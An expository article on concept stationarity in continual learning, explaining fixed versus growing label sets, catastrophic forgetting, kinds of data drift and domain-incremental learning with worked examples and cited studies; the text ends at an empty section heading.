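# Concept stationarity in continual learning: fixed label sets and the arrival of new classes

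## Classifiers that keep learning after their first training

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that keep learning from new data after their first training, without losing what they learned before. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, a label from a list called the label set. The inputs rarely stay the same for long. A street camera records snow in January and glare in July, and new kinds of bicycle appear every year. The label set may stay the same, or it may change too, for example if somebody wants the camera to report scooters as well.

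In *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021) gave the name *concept stationarity* to the case in which the designer fixes the set of labels at the start and only the data may change. Their example is an urban camera that detects bicycles and keeps improving. New footage either shows a bicycle or doesn't, so the camera never needs a new label. This assumption matters because of how a neural network produces a label and what later training does to the network.

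### From an input to a label

A neural network that classifies has two parts. The feature extractor, which is nearly all of the network, turns the raw input into a vector of numbers, the features. The output layer, or classification head, comes last and has one unit per label. Each unit computes a score for its label from the features. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, write the whole as

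$$f(x) = h(\phi(x)), \qquad h(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $x$ is the input, $\phi$ the feature extractor and $h$ the output layer. The matrix $W$ holds one set of weights for each label, $b$ holds one constant for each, and the network's prediction is the label with the highest score.

The label set therefore determines the size of the network's output layer. A classifier with ten labels has ten output units, and if a second round of training adds five new classes, the layer has to grow to fifteen, as Casciotti and Mesaros (2026) explain for a sound-recognition network in *Investigating catastrophic forgetting in sound event classification*. A bicycle camera never needs more than two units, one for "bicycle" and one for "no bicycle".

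Raw scores can be any numbers, negative ones included. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. For a label $j$ with score $o_j$,

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}.$$

A worked example in *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, has three labels, cat, chicken and dog, and an image with scores of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. Dividing each by their sum (13.09, computed before rounding) gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Because the sum includes every label on the list, each probability depends on all the scores. Adding a fourth label, horse, with a score of 2.2 lowers the probability of chicken from 0.69 to 0.41, although chicken's own score has not changed. The probabilities for the animal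 labels also sum to one when the image is a photograph of a tractor.

Training requires a measure of how wrong a prediction was, usually the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the image shows a chicken, the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, about 0.37, and if it shows a dog, the loss is $-\ln 0.10$, about 2.30. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct label approaches one, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

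The network learns in small steps that reduce this loss. For each score, the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is one for the correct label and zero for the rest. For the chicken, this gives 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10, and a training step moves the scores in the opposite direction, raising chicken and lowering cat and dog. Every labelled example raises the score of its own label and lowers each of the others in proportion to the probability the network gave it.

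Some problems allow several labels at once. A recording can contain both a siren and rain, for example, so Casciotti and Mesaros replace the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each label, which maps that label's score to a value between zero and one. These values don't have to sum to one, so several labels can have high values at the same time.

### Data in sequence, and forgetting

In ordinary training, engineers collect all the data first, and the network learns from the whole set. In continual learning, the data arrive as a *stream*, a sequence of portions. The learner has free access only to the current portion and anything it has stored from earlier ones.

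The *context* changes along the stream. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, define a context as an underlying distribution from which observations come. Lesort and colleagues treat the context as a hidden variable. The data follow one fixed distribution while this variable keeps the same value, and the distribution changes when the value changes. In practice, a context is a stretch of the stream in which the data keep the same statistical properties, and many papers call it a task. For the street camera, dry-weather footage could be one context and snow the next. Sharp borders between contexts are convenient but not required. The 2022 definition also lets each observation come from a mixture of contexts whose proportions shift over time, so autumn can gradually turn into winter, and winter can come back.

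Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025) write in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* that researchers usually build benchmarks by splitting a standard classification dataset into parts with no classes in common and presenting the parts one after another. This set-up is simple and easy to reproduce, and many methods have never been tested any other way. It is poorly suited to studying fixed label sets, because each part introduces new classes.

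A neural network trained in the ordinary way on such a stream tends to lose its earlier abilities quickly and drastically, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) trace its history in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that the damage might be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task could mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) found otherwise. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network 17 sums involving the number one, then 17 involving the number two. After one round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set properly.

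The network loses what it learned from the old data because training changes the weights to lower the loss on the current data, and that loss no longer includes the old data. The network is large enough to learn both, since it does so when old and new examples alternate during training.

The damage can affect the classifier's features or its output layer. To find out which, Lanzillotta and colleagues freeze the features after training and fit a new linear output layer, a "linear probe", to the old classes. If the probe does well where the network's own output layer fails, the features still separate the old classes and only the output layer is at fault. The researchers call this shallow forgetting, and use the term deep forgetting for cases where the features no longer separate the classes. In their image experiments, a small store of old examples was enough to prevent deep forgetting, but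 preventing shallow forgetting required a much larger one. Networks previously trained on other data showed hardly any deep forgetting.

Casciotti and Mesaros also attribute forgetting mainly to the output layer. Their network learned 30 sound classes first and then four further groups of five. When they froze the feature extractor after the first stage, performance on earlier groups fell by only about half a point of mean average precision (a score for how well the network ranks correct labels above wrong ones) on the AudioSet collection with classes in random order. Variants that protected selected filters in the extractor lost roughly 14 to 17 points. The set-up favours this result, though, because the training loss covered only the current group's classes, so little could disturb the old output units once the features were frozen. The experiment is therefore better evidence that stable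 features protect old classes than that forgetting starts in the output layer.

A model's size and prior training also affect how much it forgets. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) covers large robot-control models that learned ten manipulation tasks in a row. Without any old data, one of them lost an average of about 70 percentage points of success on earlier tasks in one test suite. When a fifth of the old data was mixed in, the loss disappeared. Even with 2% of the old data, the large models lost only 10 to 20 points, while small models trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. These models produce movements, not labels, so the figures don't carry over directly to classifiers, but they suggest that forgetting remains severe without old data and that large pretrained models need surprisingly little of it.

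The common remedy in industry is to periodically retrain the entire network from scratch on old and new data together. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, documents an October 2025 seminar of 23 researchers who still regarded this as the prevailing practice for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular uses, and judged it unsustainable. In research, training on all the data at once, called *joint training*, is the usual reference for how well a continual learner could perform.

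### Three scenarios

How much a learner has to retain depends on what it must answer afterwards. In an example from a 2022 article by van de Ven and colleagues, a network first learns about cats and dogs, and later about cows and horses. The article distinguishes three scenarios and also defines them formally, by the role that the context plays in the function to learn.

In *task-incremental learning*, the network always receives each input along with its context. If a picture is identified as coming from the second batch, the network only has to choose between cow and horse. It never has to distinguish a cat from a cow. The network can have a separate output layer for each batch. Its designer could even train a separate network for each batch, which would prevent forgetting entirely. Learning the piano and then the violin is similar, because a player can always see which instrument is in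 front of them.

In *class-incremental learning*, the network must choose among cat, dog, cow and horse without being told which round of training a picture's class comes from. Retaining what it learned in the first round and learning the second well is not enough, because it must also tell a cat from a cow, and neither round included both.

In *domain-incremental learning*, later batches bring no new labels. For example, a network might learn to tell cats from dogs in indoor photographs and later in outdoor ones. At test time it can classify a picture without being told where it was taken, because the possible labels are the same in both places. Lesort and colleagues call concept stationarity "akin to" this scenario, and their bicycle camera example fits it well.

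The same images can fit either scenario, depending on which labels the designer chooses. For example, handwritten digits might arrive in pairs, with zeros and ones first, twos and threes next, and so on up to nine. A classifier that sorts them into even and odd uses the same two labels throughout, while the label list for one that identifies each digit grows to ten.

### Families of method

Researchers have proposed many methods to reduce forgetting, which the 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues groups by strategy. *Parameter regularisation* adds a penalty to the loss for changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data. *Functional regularisation* penalises changes in the network's outputs on a chosen set of inputs, so individual weights can still change. *Replay* mixes stored or generated examples of earlier data into the new training. *Template-based classification* learns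 one template per class, such as the average feature vector of its examples, and assigns each input to the class whose template fits it best.

The bicycle camera and the network that learns cows after cats could use the same feature extractor and replay method, but their output layers would have different tasks. The camera has to choose between the same two classes under new conditions, while the network has to make comparisons that no training batch contained. How does a fixed set of classes help a learner, and what does the learner lose when that set changes?

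## What the assumption says: the number, identity and meaning of labels

What a learner gains from a fixed label set depends on exactly what stays fixed. Lesort and colleagues mention only the number of labels in their one-sentence definition, but their bicycle camera also keeps the same two labels throughout. This distinction matters for other systems, though not for the camera.

### The neighbouring assumptions

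The definition belongs to a list of simplifying assumptions about data streams. An algorithm that relies on such an assumption has fewer possible solutions to search through and may need less supervision, but it also depends on the assumption being true. The list has four others:

- *Target stationarity* means that the correct label for a given input never changes.
- *Finite world* means that only a limited number of inputs can occur, so a learner will eventually have seen them all, as in a board game.
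- *Criterion stationarity* means that the training objective stays the same. The camera's objective is to detect bicycles, however much the footage changes.
- *Non-backtracking chain* means that everything comes up for learning once and never returns. Most benchmarks work like this because it makes forgetting easy to measure. Lesort and colleagues consider it rarely true in real use and advise against methods that exploit it.

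These assumptions are independent of each other. The camera has the same two labels and one objective for as long as it runs, but the number of possible street scenes has no practical limit, and snow comes back every winter.

Target stationarity is defined as a static $P(x \mid y)$ "or" a static $P(y \mid x)$, but these are different conditions. $P(x \mid y)$ describes what the members of a class look like, and $P(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of a label for a particular input. Bicycles look different in snow, so $P(x \mid \text{bicycle})$ changes, but a snow-covered bicycle is still a bicycle. If $P(x \mid y)$ had to stay static, the camera could never record a new kind of bicycle. A static $P(y \mid x)$ is therefore the condition that fits.

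### Which changes it excludes

Lesort and colleagues also classify the ways in which data can change. In *real concept drift*, the correct label for the same input changes:

$$P_t(y \mid x) \neq P_{t+1}(y \mid x), \qquad P_t(x) = P_{t+1}(x).$$

Their example is a recommendation system whose user likes different things in different moods. In *virtual drift*, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ doesn't. They distinguish two kinds. *Domain drift* brings new inputs for known labels, so that $P(x)$ changes while both $P(y)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ stay the same. *Virtual concept drift* brings inputs with new labels, which they write as

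$$P_t(y) \neq P_{t+1}(y), \qquad P_t(x \mid y) = P_{t+1}(x \mid y).$$

Concept stationarity rules out the arrival of new labels, but not everything that this last formula covers. If fewer people cycle in January, the share of images with a bicycle falls while the bicycles look the same. The formula then holds, although the camera needs no new label. Sun, Tang and colleagues separate the two events in *Online Ensemble Learning of Data Streams with Gradually Evolved Classes*. They write $C_t$ for the set of classes with a positive probability at time $t$, and they say a class *emerges* at time $t$ if it belongs to $C_t$ and to none of the earlier sets. A seasonal dip in cycling changes the probabilities within $C_t$, but no class emerges.

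The assumption is compatible with domain drift, which is what the camera keeps learning from. It can also be compatible with real concept drift. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes a reader of property news who is looking for an apartment, so articles on dwelling houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not. After buying a home, the reader starts planning a holiday, and the two kinds of article swap labels. The label set is still "relevant" and "not relevant", but the old classifier now gets both kinds of article wrong.

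### Two meanings of "concept"

A stream can have concept stationarity and concept drift at the same time because the word "concept" means something different in each term.

In research on drift, a concept is a probability distribution. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of inputs and labels, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses the same definition. By this definition, the first snowfall gives the bicycle camera a new concept, because the distribution of its images has changed. Other authors use the word more narrowly, for the relation between input and label. Lesort and colleagues do this themselves when they discuss drift, describing the concept as the sense that $y$ gives to $x$. A reader who takes "concept stationarity" in that sense will think it means a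 fixed relation between inputs and labels, which Lesort and colleagues call target stationarity.

A software paper that Lesort co-wrote in the same year helps explain their choice of name. In *Continuum*, Douillard and Lesort (2021) use "concept" for a labelled object, so two objects with different labels are two concepts. They contrast streams that bring new concepts with streams that bring new instances of the same concepts. Concept stationarity then means that no new concepts arrive. The usage has a long history. Webb and colleagues report that the classical definition of a concept was a set of objects, such as the set of all bicycles.

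### Number, identity or meaning

"The labels stay fixed" can mean that their number, identity or meaning stays fixed. Let $\mathcal{Y}_t$ be the set of labels that the system may output at time $t$. The number of labels is fixed if $|\mathcal{Y}_t| = |\mathcal{Y}_0|$, and their identity is fixed if $\mathcal{Y}_t = \mathcal{Y}_0$. Their meaning is fixed if, in addition, $P_t(y \mid x)$ stays the same for every input and label. Some cases meet only some of these conditions.

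| Case | Number | Identity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather changes around the bicycle camera | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| A shop retires one product and replaces it with a new one | Fixed | Changes | Fixed for the products that remain |
| Doctors merge two diseases into one | Falls by one | Changes | Changes |
| A ten-unit output layer has names for ten digits but data for only four | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
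| The reader of property news buys a home | Fixed | Fixed | Changes |

The shop example shows why counting labels is not enough. The shop's classifier has as many labels as before, but it has to recognise a product it was not trained on. If the engineers reuse the old product's output unit for the new one, the output layer also stays the same size, but that unit's weights are still fitted to a product the shop no longer sells.

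Researchers disagree about whether a system needs to do anything about a class that has disappeared, such as a retired product. Zhou (2022), in *Open-environment Machine Learning*, writes that the system can ignore it. Sun and colleagues want to remove its effects, because classifiers that vote together can interfere with each other. Older classifiers may assign examples of a new class to the vanished one, which weakens the votes of newer classifiers that have learned the new class. This seems a real danger when a new product closely resembles the one it replaced. Classes can also return, as festival topics do on Twitter, so the method of Sun and colleagues switches off the model for a vanished class but keeps it in case the class comes back.

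The merged diseases break all three conditions. Lesort and colleagues discuss the reverse case, in which medical researchers split what they had regarded as one disease into two. They class this as real concept drift, since the labels change while the symptoms in the data may stay the same. But the number of labels also changes, which violates concept stationarity. The assumption therefore doesn't correspond neatly to one type of drift. Real concept drift is compatible with it only when the list of labels stays the same, as with the news reader.

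The ten-unit layer is the most troublesome case in the table. Suppose a network learns handwritten digits two at a time, and its designer creates all ten output units at the start. The list of labels never changes, so the network satisfies the one-sentence definition, but it is still learning new classes with each pair, which is a standard class-incremental benchmark. *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints* (Masud, Gao and colleagues, 2009) defines a class as novel until at least one of the system's current models has trained on examples of it, so the later digits would count as novel. Naming a unit "seven" teaches the network nothing about sevens, and until the first seven arrives, training only pushes that unit's score down.

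Lesort and colleagues close this gap elsewhere in their paper, in the formal description of a scenario that they call *lifelong learning* and connect with domain drift. Write $\Omega_{c}$ for the set of labels that occur in context $c$. For an earlier context $c_1$ and a later one $c_2$, they require

$$\Omega_{c_2} \subseteq \Omega_{c_1},$$

so every label in the later context must already have occurred in the earlier one. The digit network fails this test as soon as its second pair arrives. The scenario also excludes real concept drift, which means that it fixes the labels' meaning too. For a learner, the useful form of concept stationarity lies between this scenario and the one-sentence definition: the same labels stay on the list, and the first context contains examples of all of them. Whether the labels also keep their meaning is better treated as a separate assumption, since the news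 reader's interests can change without any change to the list.

### Does a new class leave the old labels alone?

By placing new classes under virtual drift, Lesort and colleagues imply that their arrival leaves $P(y \mid x)$ unchanged. Zhou makes a similar claim about any change in the proportions of the classes. Bayes' rule makes it possible to check:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y)\,P(x \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\,P(x \mid y')}.$$

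The sum in the denominator includes every class, so a new class can add a term to it. Take an input $x$ that has a likelihood of 0.2 under class A and 0.1 under class B, and let the two classes be equally common. Then

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 0.2}{\tfrac12 \cdot 0.2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.1} = \frac23.$$

Now add a class C under which the same input has a likelihood of 0.3, and let all three be equally common:

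$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\tfrac13 \cdot 0.2}{\tfrac13 \cdot 0.2 + \tfrac13 \cdot 0.1 + \tfrac13 \cdot 0.3} = \frac13.$$

The probability of A has halved, although the members of A look exactly as they did before. A is still twice as probable as B, but C now has a probability of one half, so the best answer has changed from A to C.

If C could never produce this input, its likelihood would be zero and $P(A \mid x)$ would still be 2/3. In general, as long as the old classes keep their proportions relative to each other,

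$$P_{\text{new}}(A \mid x) = P_{\text{old}}(A \mid x)\,\bigl(1 - P_{\text{new}}(C \mid x)\bigr).$$

The claim is therefore exactly true only when the new class doesn't overlap with the old ones. With a slight overlap, it is still nearly true. If C has a 1% chance of being the right label for some input, the old probabilities for that input shrink by 1%.

An overlapping class fits neither type of drift. In the example, $P(x)$ rises from 0.15 to 0.20, so this isn't real concept drift as Lesort and colleagues define it. $P(y \mid x)$ also changes, so it isn't virtual drift either. It would have to be a combination of their basic types, which they allow.

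In their defence, their formal account of incremental learning requires different contexts to have disjoint inputs as well as disjoint labels. Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort (2022) conclude in *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* that the annotation of a given data point never changes in the usual benchmarks, because each part of the stream has its own classes. Fixed annotations are a reasonable assumption for clear images of digits.

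In medical diagnosis, the same symptoms, such as a fever and a cough, can fit many diseases. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, consider a diagnostic system that meets a new disease such as COVID-19. They assume that the known diseases keep their symptoms, so $P(x \mid y)$ is fixed for those diseases, and use Bayes' rule to work out a new $P(y \mid x)$. To estimate how common the new disease is from unlabelled patients, they need some set of symptoms that it never produces. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, object that such separation conditions fail even for the normal distribution, whose density never reaches zero, and propose a model that allows classes to overlap.

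Suppose the city wants the bicycle camera to report scooters as well. Scooters have been in the footage all along, labelled "no bicycle". The images stay the same but their correct label changes, which is real concept drift by the paper's definition. The paper describes the same pattern in image segmentation, where annotators may first mark an object as background and later give it a class of its own. The effect of a new class therefore depends partly on whether its examples were already in the stream. If they were absent, the old annotations remain correct, but if they were present under another label, the system has to unlearn that label for them.

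This may be one reason why some papers treat new classes as a cause of real drift and others as a cause of virtual drift. Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues listed them under real concept drift in *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019), but two years later Lesort and different co-authors put them under virtual drift. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) also treats a change in the number of classes as a cause of real drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) drops the distinction, arguing that it is not essential in practice because the probability of a class given an input depends on the distribution of inputs within each class. The example with A, B and C shows this dependence, but it is still necessary to determine whether a learner's old answers remain correct.

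### The same assumption in other fields

Researchers in data-stream mining, who build classifiers for data that arrive continuously and often too fast to store, identified the assumption earlier. Masud and colleagues observed in 2009 that most existing methods took the total number of classes to be fixed. They call the emergence of a novel class *concept-evolution* and keep it apart from concept drift. One of their examples is a system for detecting network intrusions, which may meet a new kind of attack at any time. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) expresses concept evolution as a growing set of labels:

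$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{on}} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{off}} \cup \{\ell_{\text{novel}_1}, \dots, \ell_{\text{novel}_k}\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^{\text{off}}$ contains the labels from initial training and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{on}}$ those in use once new data arrive. Concept stationarity means no concept evolution, though concept drift may still occur. However, Komorniczak (2026) notes in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* that a novel class changes $P(X)$ even before anyone has labelled it, so its arrival can also be read as a special case of concept drift. Sun and colleagues prefer the name *class evolution*, which covers the disappearance and return of classes as well as their emergence.

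In continual learning, *Sequoia* (Normandin, Golemo and colleagues, 2021) describes the assumption as a *shared action space*, where an action is anything the system outputs, including a predicted label. The three people who named concept stationarity also worked on this paper. *Sequoia* uses the shared space to distinguish domain-incremental from class-incremental learning. It cites earlier work by Farquhar and Gal, who use the term *shared output space* and found that forgetting is much harder to avoid without one.

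Zhou calls conventional machine learning "close-environment" because it assumes that the classes, the features that describe each input, the data distribution and the objective all stay constant. For classes, this means that the true label $\hat{y}$ of any future input belongs to the label set known in advance, $\hat{y} \in \mathcal{Y}$. His counterexample is a system that uses sensors to monitor a forest for diseases. Nobody can list every possible disease beforehand, since an invasive insect may bring one that the region has never had.

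A designer can always make the one-sentence definition true by keeping the list unchanged, but Zhou's condition also depends on which diseases appear in the forest. If the monitor has ten named diseases, its list can stay at ten for years while an eleventh spreads. The bicycle camera avoids this problem because "no bicycle" covers every image without a bicycle, so the correct label is always on the list. An "other disease" label would do the same for the forest monitor, but naming the eleventh disease later would change the correct answer for inputs that the monitor had learned to label "other disease".

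## Domain-incremental learning and what fixed labels give the learner

Experiments with a fixed label set are usually called domain-incremental learning, a scenario that Lesort and colleagues describe as "akin to" concept stationarity. Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026) give a medical example in *Continual Learning without Continual Training*. When a diagnostic model moves to another hospital, the scanners and patients change but the list of diagnoses stays the same. If doctors then define a new disease, the list grows and the problem becomes class-incremental. Both changes occurred at once in the COVID-19 pandemic, when chest X-ray models needed a new label and scanners and patients also differed between hospitals.

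### The mappings

In their 2022 article, van de Ven and colleagues describe every training example by three things: an input $x \in \mathcal{X}$, a context $c \in \mathcal{C}$, and a label $y \in \mathcal{Y}$ that separates the classes within that context. They define each scenario by the function that the learner has to learn:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{task-incremental:} \quad & f: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{Y} \\
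\text{domain-incremental:} \quad & f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y} \\
\text{class-incremental:} \quad & f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{Y}
\end{aligned}
$$

The context is an input to the function in task-incremental learning, part of the output in class-incremental learning, and absent from the function in domain-incremental learning.

When the handwritten digits arrive in pairs, from zeros and ones to eights and nines, $y$ only has to separate the even digit from the odd one within each pair. A seven is the odd digit of the fourth pair. A domain-incremental learner has to answer "odd", which it can do without knowing the pair, while a class-incremental learner has to answer "seven", which determines both the pair and the parity. Networks rarely work out the pair as a separate step, since ten output units can score the ten digits directly, but choosing between a three and a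 seven still means choosing between the second pair and the fourth.

Whether a class is new therefore depends on the question the learner has to answer. The first sevens are a new class for a learner that names digits, but only a new kind of odd digit for one that judges parity. The supplement to van de Ven and colleagues' article gives a similar example in which cats and chickens come first, then dogs and ducks. "Is it a mammal or a bird?" has the same two possible answers throughout, but "Is it a cat, a chicken, a dog or a duck?" has two at first and four later.

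New classes can appear without any new kind of object. In the Permuted MNIST benchmark, every context contains all ten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a fixed order specific to that context. Researchers usually ask the learner only for the digit, which keeps the label set at ten. If the learner must also identify the shuffle, each new context adds ten classes.

A shared label list doesn't guarantee that the contexts have anything else in common. A learner that can tell mammals from birds may recognise fur or feathers on an animal it has never seen. But a digit's shape doesn't show whether it is even or odd, so learning that zero is even and one is odd doesn't help with six or seven. The parity classifier keeps the same two labels but still has to learn every digit's shape.

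### How close "akin" is

Domain-incremental learning requires a shared label set, because the set $\mathcal{Y}$ is the same in every context. The reverse doesn't hold, and a label set can stay fixed in at least three other situations:

- *Nothing changes.* A camera in a windowless corridor may record the same distribution of images for years. Its labels are fixed, but it has only one context and nothing to learn incrementally.
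- *The learner knows the context.* If someone tells a Permuted MNIST classifier which shuffle each image has, the ten labels stay the same but the problem is task-incremental.
- *The labels change their meaning.* The reader of property news keeps the labels "relevant" and "not relevant" after buying a home, but many articles now need the opposite label.

Concept stationarity is therefore necessary but not sufficient for domain-incremental learning. The data must also change, and the learner must work without being given the context at test time.

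There is less agreement on whether the labels must also keep their meaning. *Recurrent Domain Incremental Adaptation of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) requires a fixed label set and, separately, explicitly assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same across domains. It treats any other kind of change as out of scope. Shi and Wang (2023), in *A Unified Approach to Domain Incremental Learning with Memory*, give each domain its own labelling rule, so the same input could have different labels in two domains.

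### What the learner gains

Douillard and Lesort regard a designer's assumptions about the data as weak supervision, because these assumptions give the algorithm information it would otherwise have to learn. A fixed label set helps the learner in several ways.

With a fixed label set, every output unit can keep receiving examples of its own label. It needs them to offset examples of other labels, which lower its score. The camera's two units can receive examples of both labels in every context, because footage from any season can contain bicycles and empty streets. When a new context contains only new classes, its examples only lower the old units' scores.

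This advantage applies to networks that continue to train. Narayanan and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing their model before the stream begins. The model makes each prediction by comparing an input with a memory of labelled examples, and it learns a new hospital or a new disease when someone adds examples to that memory, without any change to its weights. The memory also determines the label set, because a class without a stored example gets a probability of zero.

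A learner with fixed labels may also be able to ignore the context. Van de Ven and colleagues explain this by the fact that every context has the same possible outputs, but identical outputs are not quite enough. The probability of a label can be written as

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c).$$

If the right label for an input is the same in every context, $P(y \mid x, c)$ doesn't depend on $c$. The probabilities $P(c \mid x)$ sum to one, so the context drops out of the equation. If the right label does depend on the context, as it does for the news reader, the context still matters even if the list of labels never changes. The learner can therefore safely ignore the context only if the meanings of the labels are fixed as well as the list.

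A designer may still choose a method that infers the context, for example by training separate components for each domain and selecting one at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues point out in their supplement that identifying the context is a class-incremental problem, because the learner must distinguish a growing number of contexts. Such a method therefore reintroduces the difficulty that a fixed label set had removed.

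Finally, one function may serve every domain. Lesort and colleagues express this as a condition on the function $f$ that the learner has to compute. In their lifelong-learning scenario, where the labels stay the same, $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$ must hold for inputs from two contexts that share a label, so the learner has to learn what a bicycle in snow has in common with a bicycle in sunshine. In their incremental scenario, $f(x_1) \neq f(x_2)$ must hold for any two inputs from different contexts, although the learner never receives such inputs together.

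A learner can benefit greatly from what the domains have in common. In *MILE*, Muralidhara, Stricker and Schuster (2026) trained networks to label every pixel of a road scene, using the same 19 labels in clear daylight, fog, rain, snow and darkness. They measured mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true areas averaged over the classes. Separate networks for each condition averaged 59.5%, while one network trained on all five at once averaged 66.9%. Fog improved most, from 60.1% to 75.7%. The datasets for the four difficult conditions were small, so data from the other conditions could help each of them a lot.

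### A bound on the error

That network was trained on all the data together. A continual learner usually has plenty of data from the current domain and only a few stored examples from earlier ones. For this situation, Shi and Wang derive an upper bound on the total error over all domains so far. They assume two labels and a deterministic rule that gives the right label in each domain.

When domain $t$ arrives, the learner has $N_t$ examples from it, $\tilde{N}_i$ stored examples from each earlier domain $i$, and the previous model $H$. Write $\epsilon_i(h)$ for the error rate of the new model $h$ in domain $i$, and $\epsilon_i(h,H)$ for the share of inputs in that domain on which $h$ and $H$ disagree. The error on an old domain then has three possible estimates:

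- *Replay.* The learner measures the error of $h$ on the stored examples. This is direct, but unreliable when there are few of them.
- *Agreement on old data.* If $h$ is wrong, either it disagrees with $H$ or $H$ is wrong too, so $\epsilon_i(h) \le \epsilon_i(h,H) + \epsilon_i(H)$. This estimate also relies on the stored examples.
- *Agreement on new data.* The learner compares $h$ with $H$ on the plentiful new examples and adds a penalty for the difference between the domains: $\epsilon_i(h) \le \epsilon_t(h,H) + \tfrac12 d(D_i,D_t) + \epsilon_i(H)$.

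The divergence $d(D_i,D_t)$ measures how much two classifiers' rate of disagreement can differ between the two domains. It is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers that the chosen type of model allows.

Shi and Wang give the three estimates weights $\gamma_i$, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, which sum to one for each old domain. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
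\sum_{i=1}^{t} \epsilon_i(h) \le\; & \hat\epsilon_t(h) + \sum_{i<t}\Bigl[\gamma_i\,\hat\epsilon_i(h) + \alpha_i\,\hat\epsilon_i(h,H) + \beta_i\,\hat\epsilon_t(h,H)\Bigr] \\
& + \sum_{i<t}\Bigl[\tfrac12\beta_i\, d(D_i,D_t) + (\alpha_i+\beta_i)\,\epsilon_i(H)\Bigr] \\
& + \sqrt{\left(\frac{\bigl(1+\sum_{i<t}\beta_i\bigr)^2}{N_t} + \sum_{i<t}\frac{(\alpha_i+\gamma_i)^2}{\tilde N_i}\right)K}.
\end{aligned}
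$$

Hats mark quantities that the learner measures on its available examples. The factor $K$ equals $8v\log(2eN/v) + 8\log(2/\delta)$, where $N$ is the total number of examples and $v$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the type of model is.

Suppose the new domain supplies 10,000 examples and the memory holds 100 from a single old domain. With all the weight on replay, the bracket under the root is $1/10{,}000 + 1/100$, and its square root is about 0.10. With all the weight on agreement on new data, the bracket is $4/10{,}000$ and the root is 0.02. The second choice reduces the sampling term to about a fifth, but it adds half the divergence and the old model's error. It is the better choice when the domains are similar and the old model was accurate.

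Agreement on new data also depends on the fixed label set. The old bicycle camera can label snowy images, and many of its answers will be right, so the new model can often agree with it and still be correct. Where $H$ is wrong about a new input, $h$ must either disagree with it or be wrong too, which gives

$$\epsilon_t(h) + \epsilon_t(h,H) \ge \epsilon_t(H).$$

If all the new images belong to a class that $H$ has no label for, $\epsilon_t(H)$ is one, and the old model's answers no longer help to label those images.

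The bound is more useful for comparing strategies than for predicting error rates. Even with a modest VC dimension of 1,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, the smaller of the two sampling terms in the example is about 3.6, although two error rates can't add up to more than 2. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) instead gives bounds that depend on the statistical link between the learner's losses and its training data, which researchers can estimate for real datasets.

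Several existing methods correspond to fixed weights in Shi and Wang's bound. Plain replay puts all the weight on $\gamma_i$, and Learning without Forgetting puts it all on $\beta_i$. Shi and Wang's own method, UDIL, adjusts the weights during training. Their experiments fit the theory reasonably well. When each domain rotated the digits a little further, UDIL reached 86.6% accuracy, against 84.3% for the best competitor. On Permuted MNIST it was slightly behind, at 92.7% against 93.0%, which Shi and Wang attribute partly to the shuffles not being meaningfully related to each other.

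In a test on 50 household objects from the CORe50 collection, recorded in 11 domains, a network that trained on the domains in turn with no protection against forgetting ended at 31.8% accuracy, although all 50 labels stayed the same. Replay with 500 stored images raised this to 66.6% and UDIL to 82.1%, while joint training reached 99.1%. Fixed labels didn't prevent forgetting in these networks, none of which had large-scale prior training.

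### Missing labels, conflicting answers and outdated examples

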